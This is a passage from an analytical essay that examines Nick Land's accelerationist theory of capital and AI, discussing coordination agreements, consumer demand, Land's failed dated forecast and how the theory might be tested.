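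If the problem is coordination, an agreement with inspections and penalties should end the race, because each company would know that the others had slowed down too. A 1987 agreement between governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked, even though any manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost business to the others. AI would be harder to restrain, though not necessarily impossible, because those chemicals were a small part of the economy and had affordable substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction costs, the greater the incentive to evade it, and that countries that gave up AI's benefits could fall behind those that didn't.

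The race may also continue because many people want what it produces. Customers are paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of roughly $150 billion a year, most of them by choice. A person may want a chatbot but not a data center next door. To conclude that human purposes no longer steer capital, one would have to show that people still wanted to stop the race after considering what they would give up.

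### Would anything prove Land wrong?

Land did once commit himself to something like a date. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian critique of his philosophy, quotes an early text in which Land announced that nothing human would be left in the near future. The text listed dates that came closer and closer together: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. If 1948 is added, each gap is half the one before and the dates converge on 2012, which is the same pattern as hyperbolic growth. The forecast failed, but Land can drop the dates without giving up the theory.

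The theory itself is much harder to refute. Unrestrained growth would confirm that the process is a runaway. Government regulation would also fit the theory, because Land regards it as a way of managing a "controlled explosion". Protests would fit too, since he predicted that people would protest and that they would be too late. Even stopping the process completely might not count against him, because he accepts in his essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology that a state or some other powerful institution could abort the singularity, perhaps in the name of friendly AI.

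A sharper objection, from Tuomas, is that if capital is beyond human understanding, nobody has grounds to expect a singularity, since capital might just as well stall or destroy itself. Tuomas also argues that Land neglects the forces that slow capitalism down, such as climate damage and strikes. That is only partly fair, because Land discusses stabilizing forces at length and even says that explosions can rarely last. Land therefore needs a reason to think that modern capitalism is an exception, and describing its feedback loop isn't enough.

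The best reply on Land's behalf is that a controlled explosion differs observably from ordinary growth. A safety valve doesn't disprove an engineer's claim that the boiler would explode without it. The claim can be tested, because pressure should build up behind the valve and escape when someone removes it. Likewise, if regulation is holding back an explosion, enforcement should get harder every year, and building should surge when the rules lapse. If the process depends on human choices, a lasting agreement should become easier to enforce as investors and engineers move to other work, and building should recover only if people want it again.

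This reply saves part of the theory. New York's moratorium could be a small test when it ends, though a surge of building in one state might consist of projects that developers had postponed. A limit on most of the world's AI chips would be a much better test. If it held for a decade with less and less enforcement, and people spent the savings on other things they had chosen, Land would be wrong to call humans a temporary host. A surge after the limit lapsed would be weaker evidence in his favor, because competitors who no longer trusted each other would start racing again even if he were wrong. To rule out that explanation, building would have to surge while a working agreement was still in force and most of the people involved still wanted it to hold.
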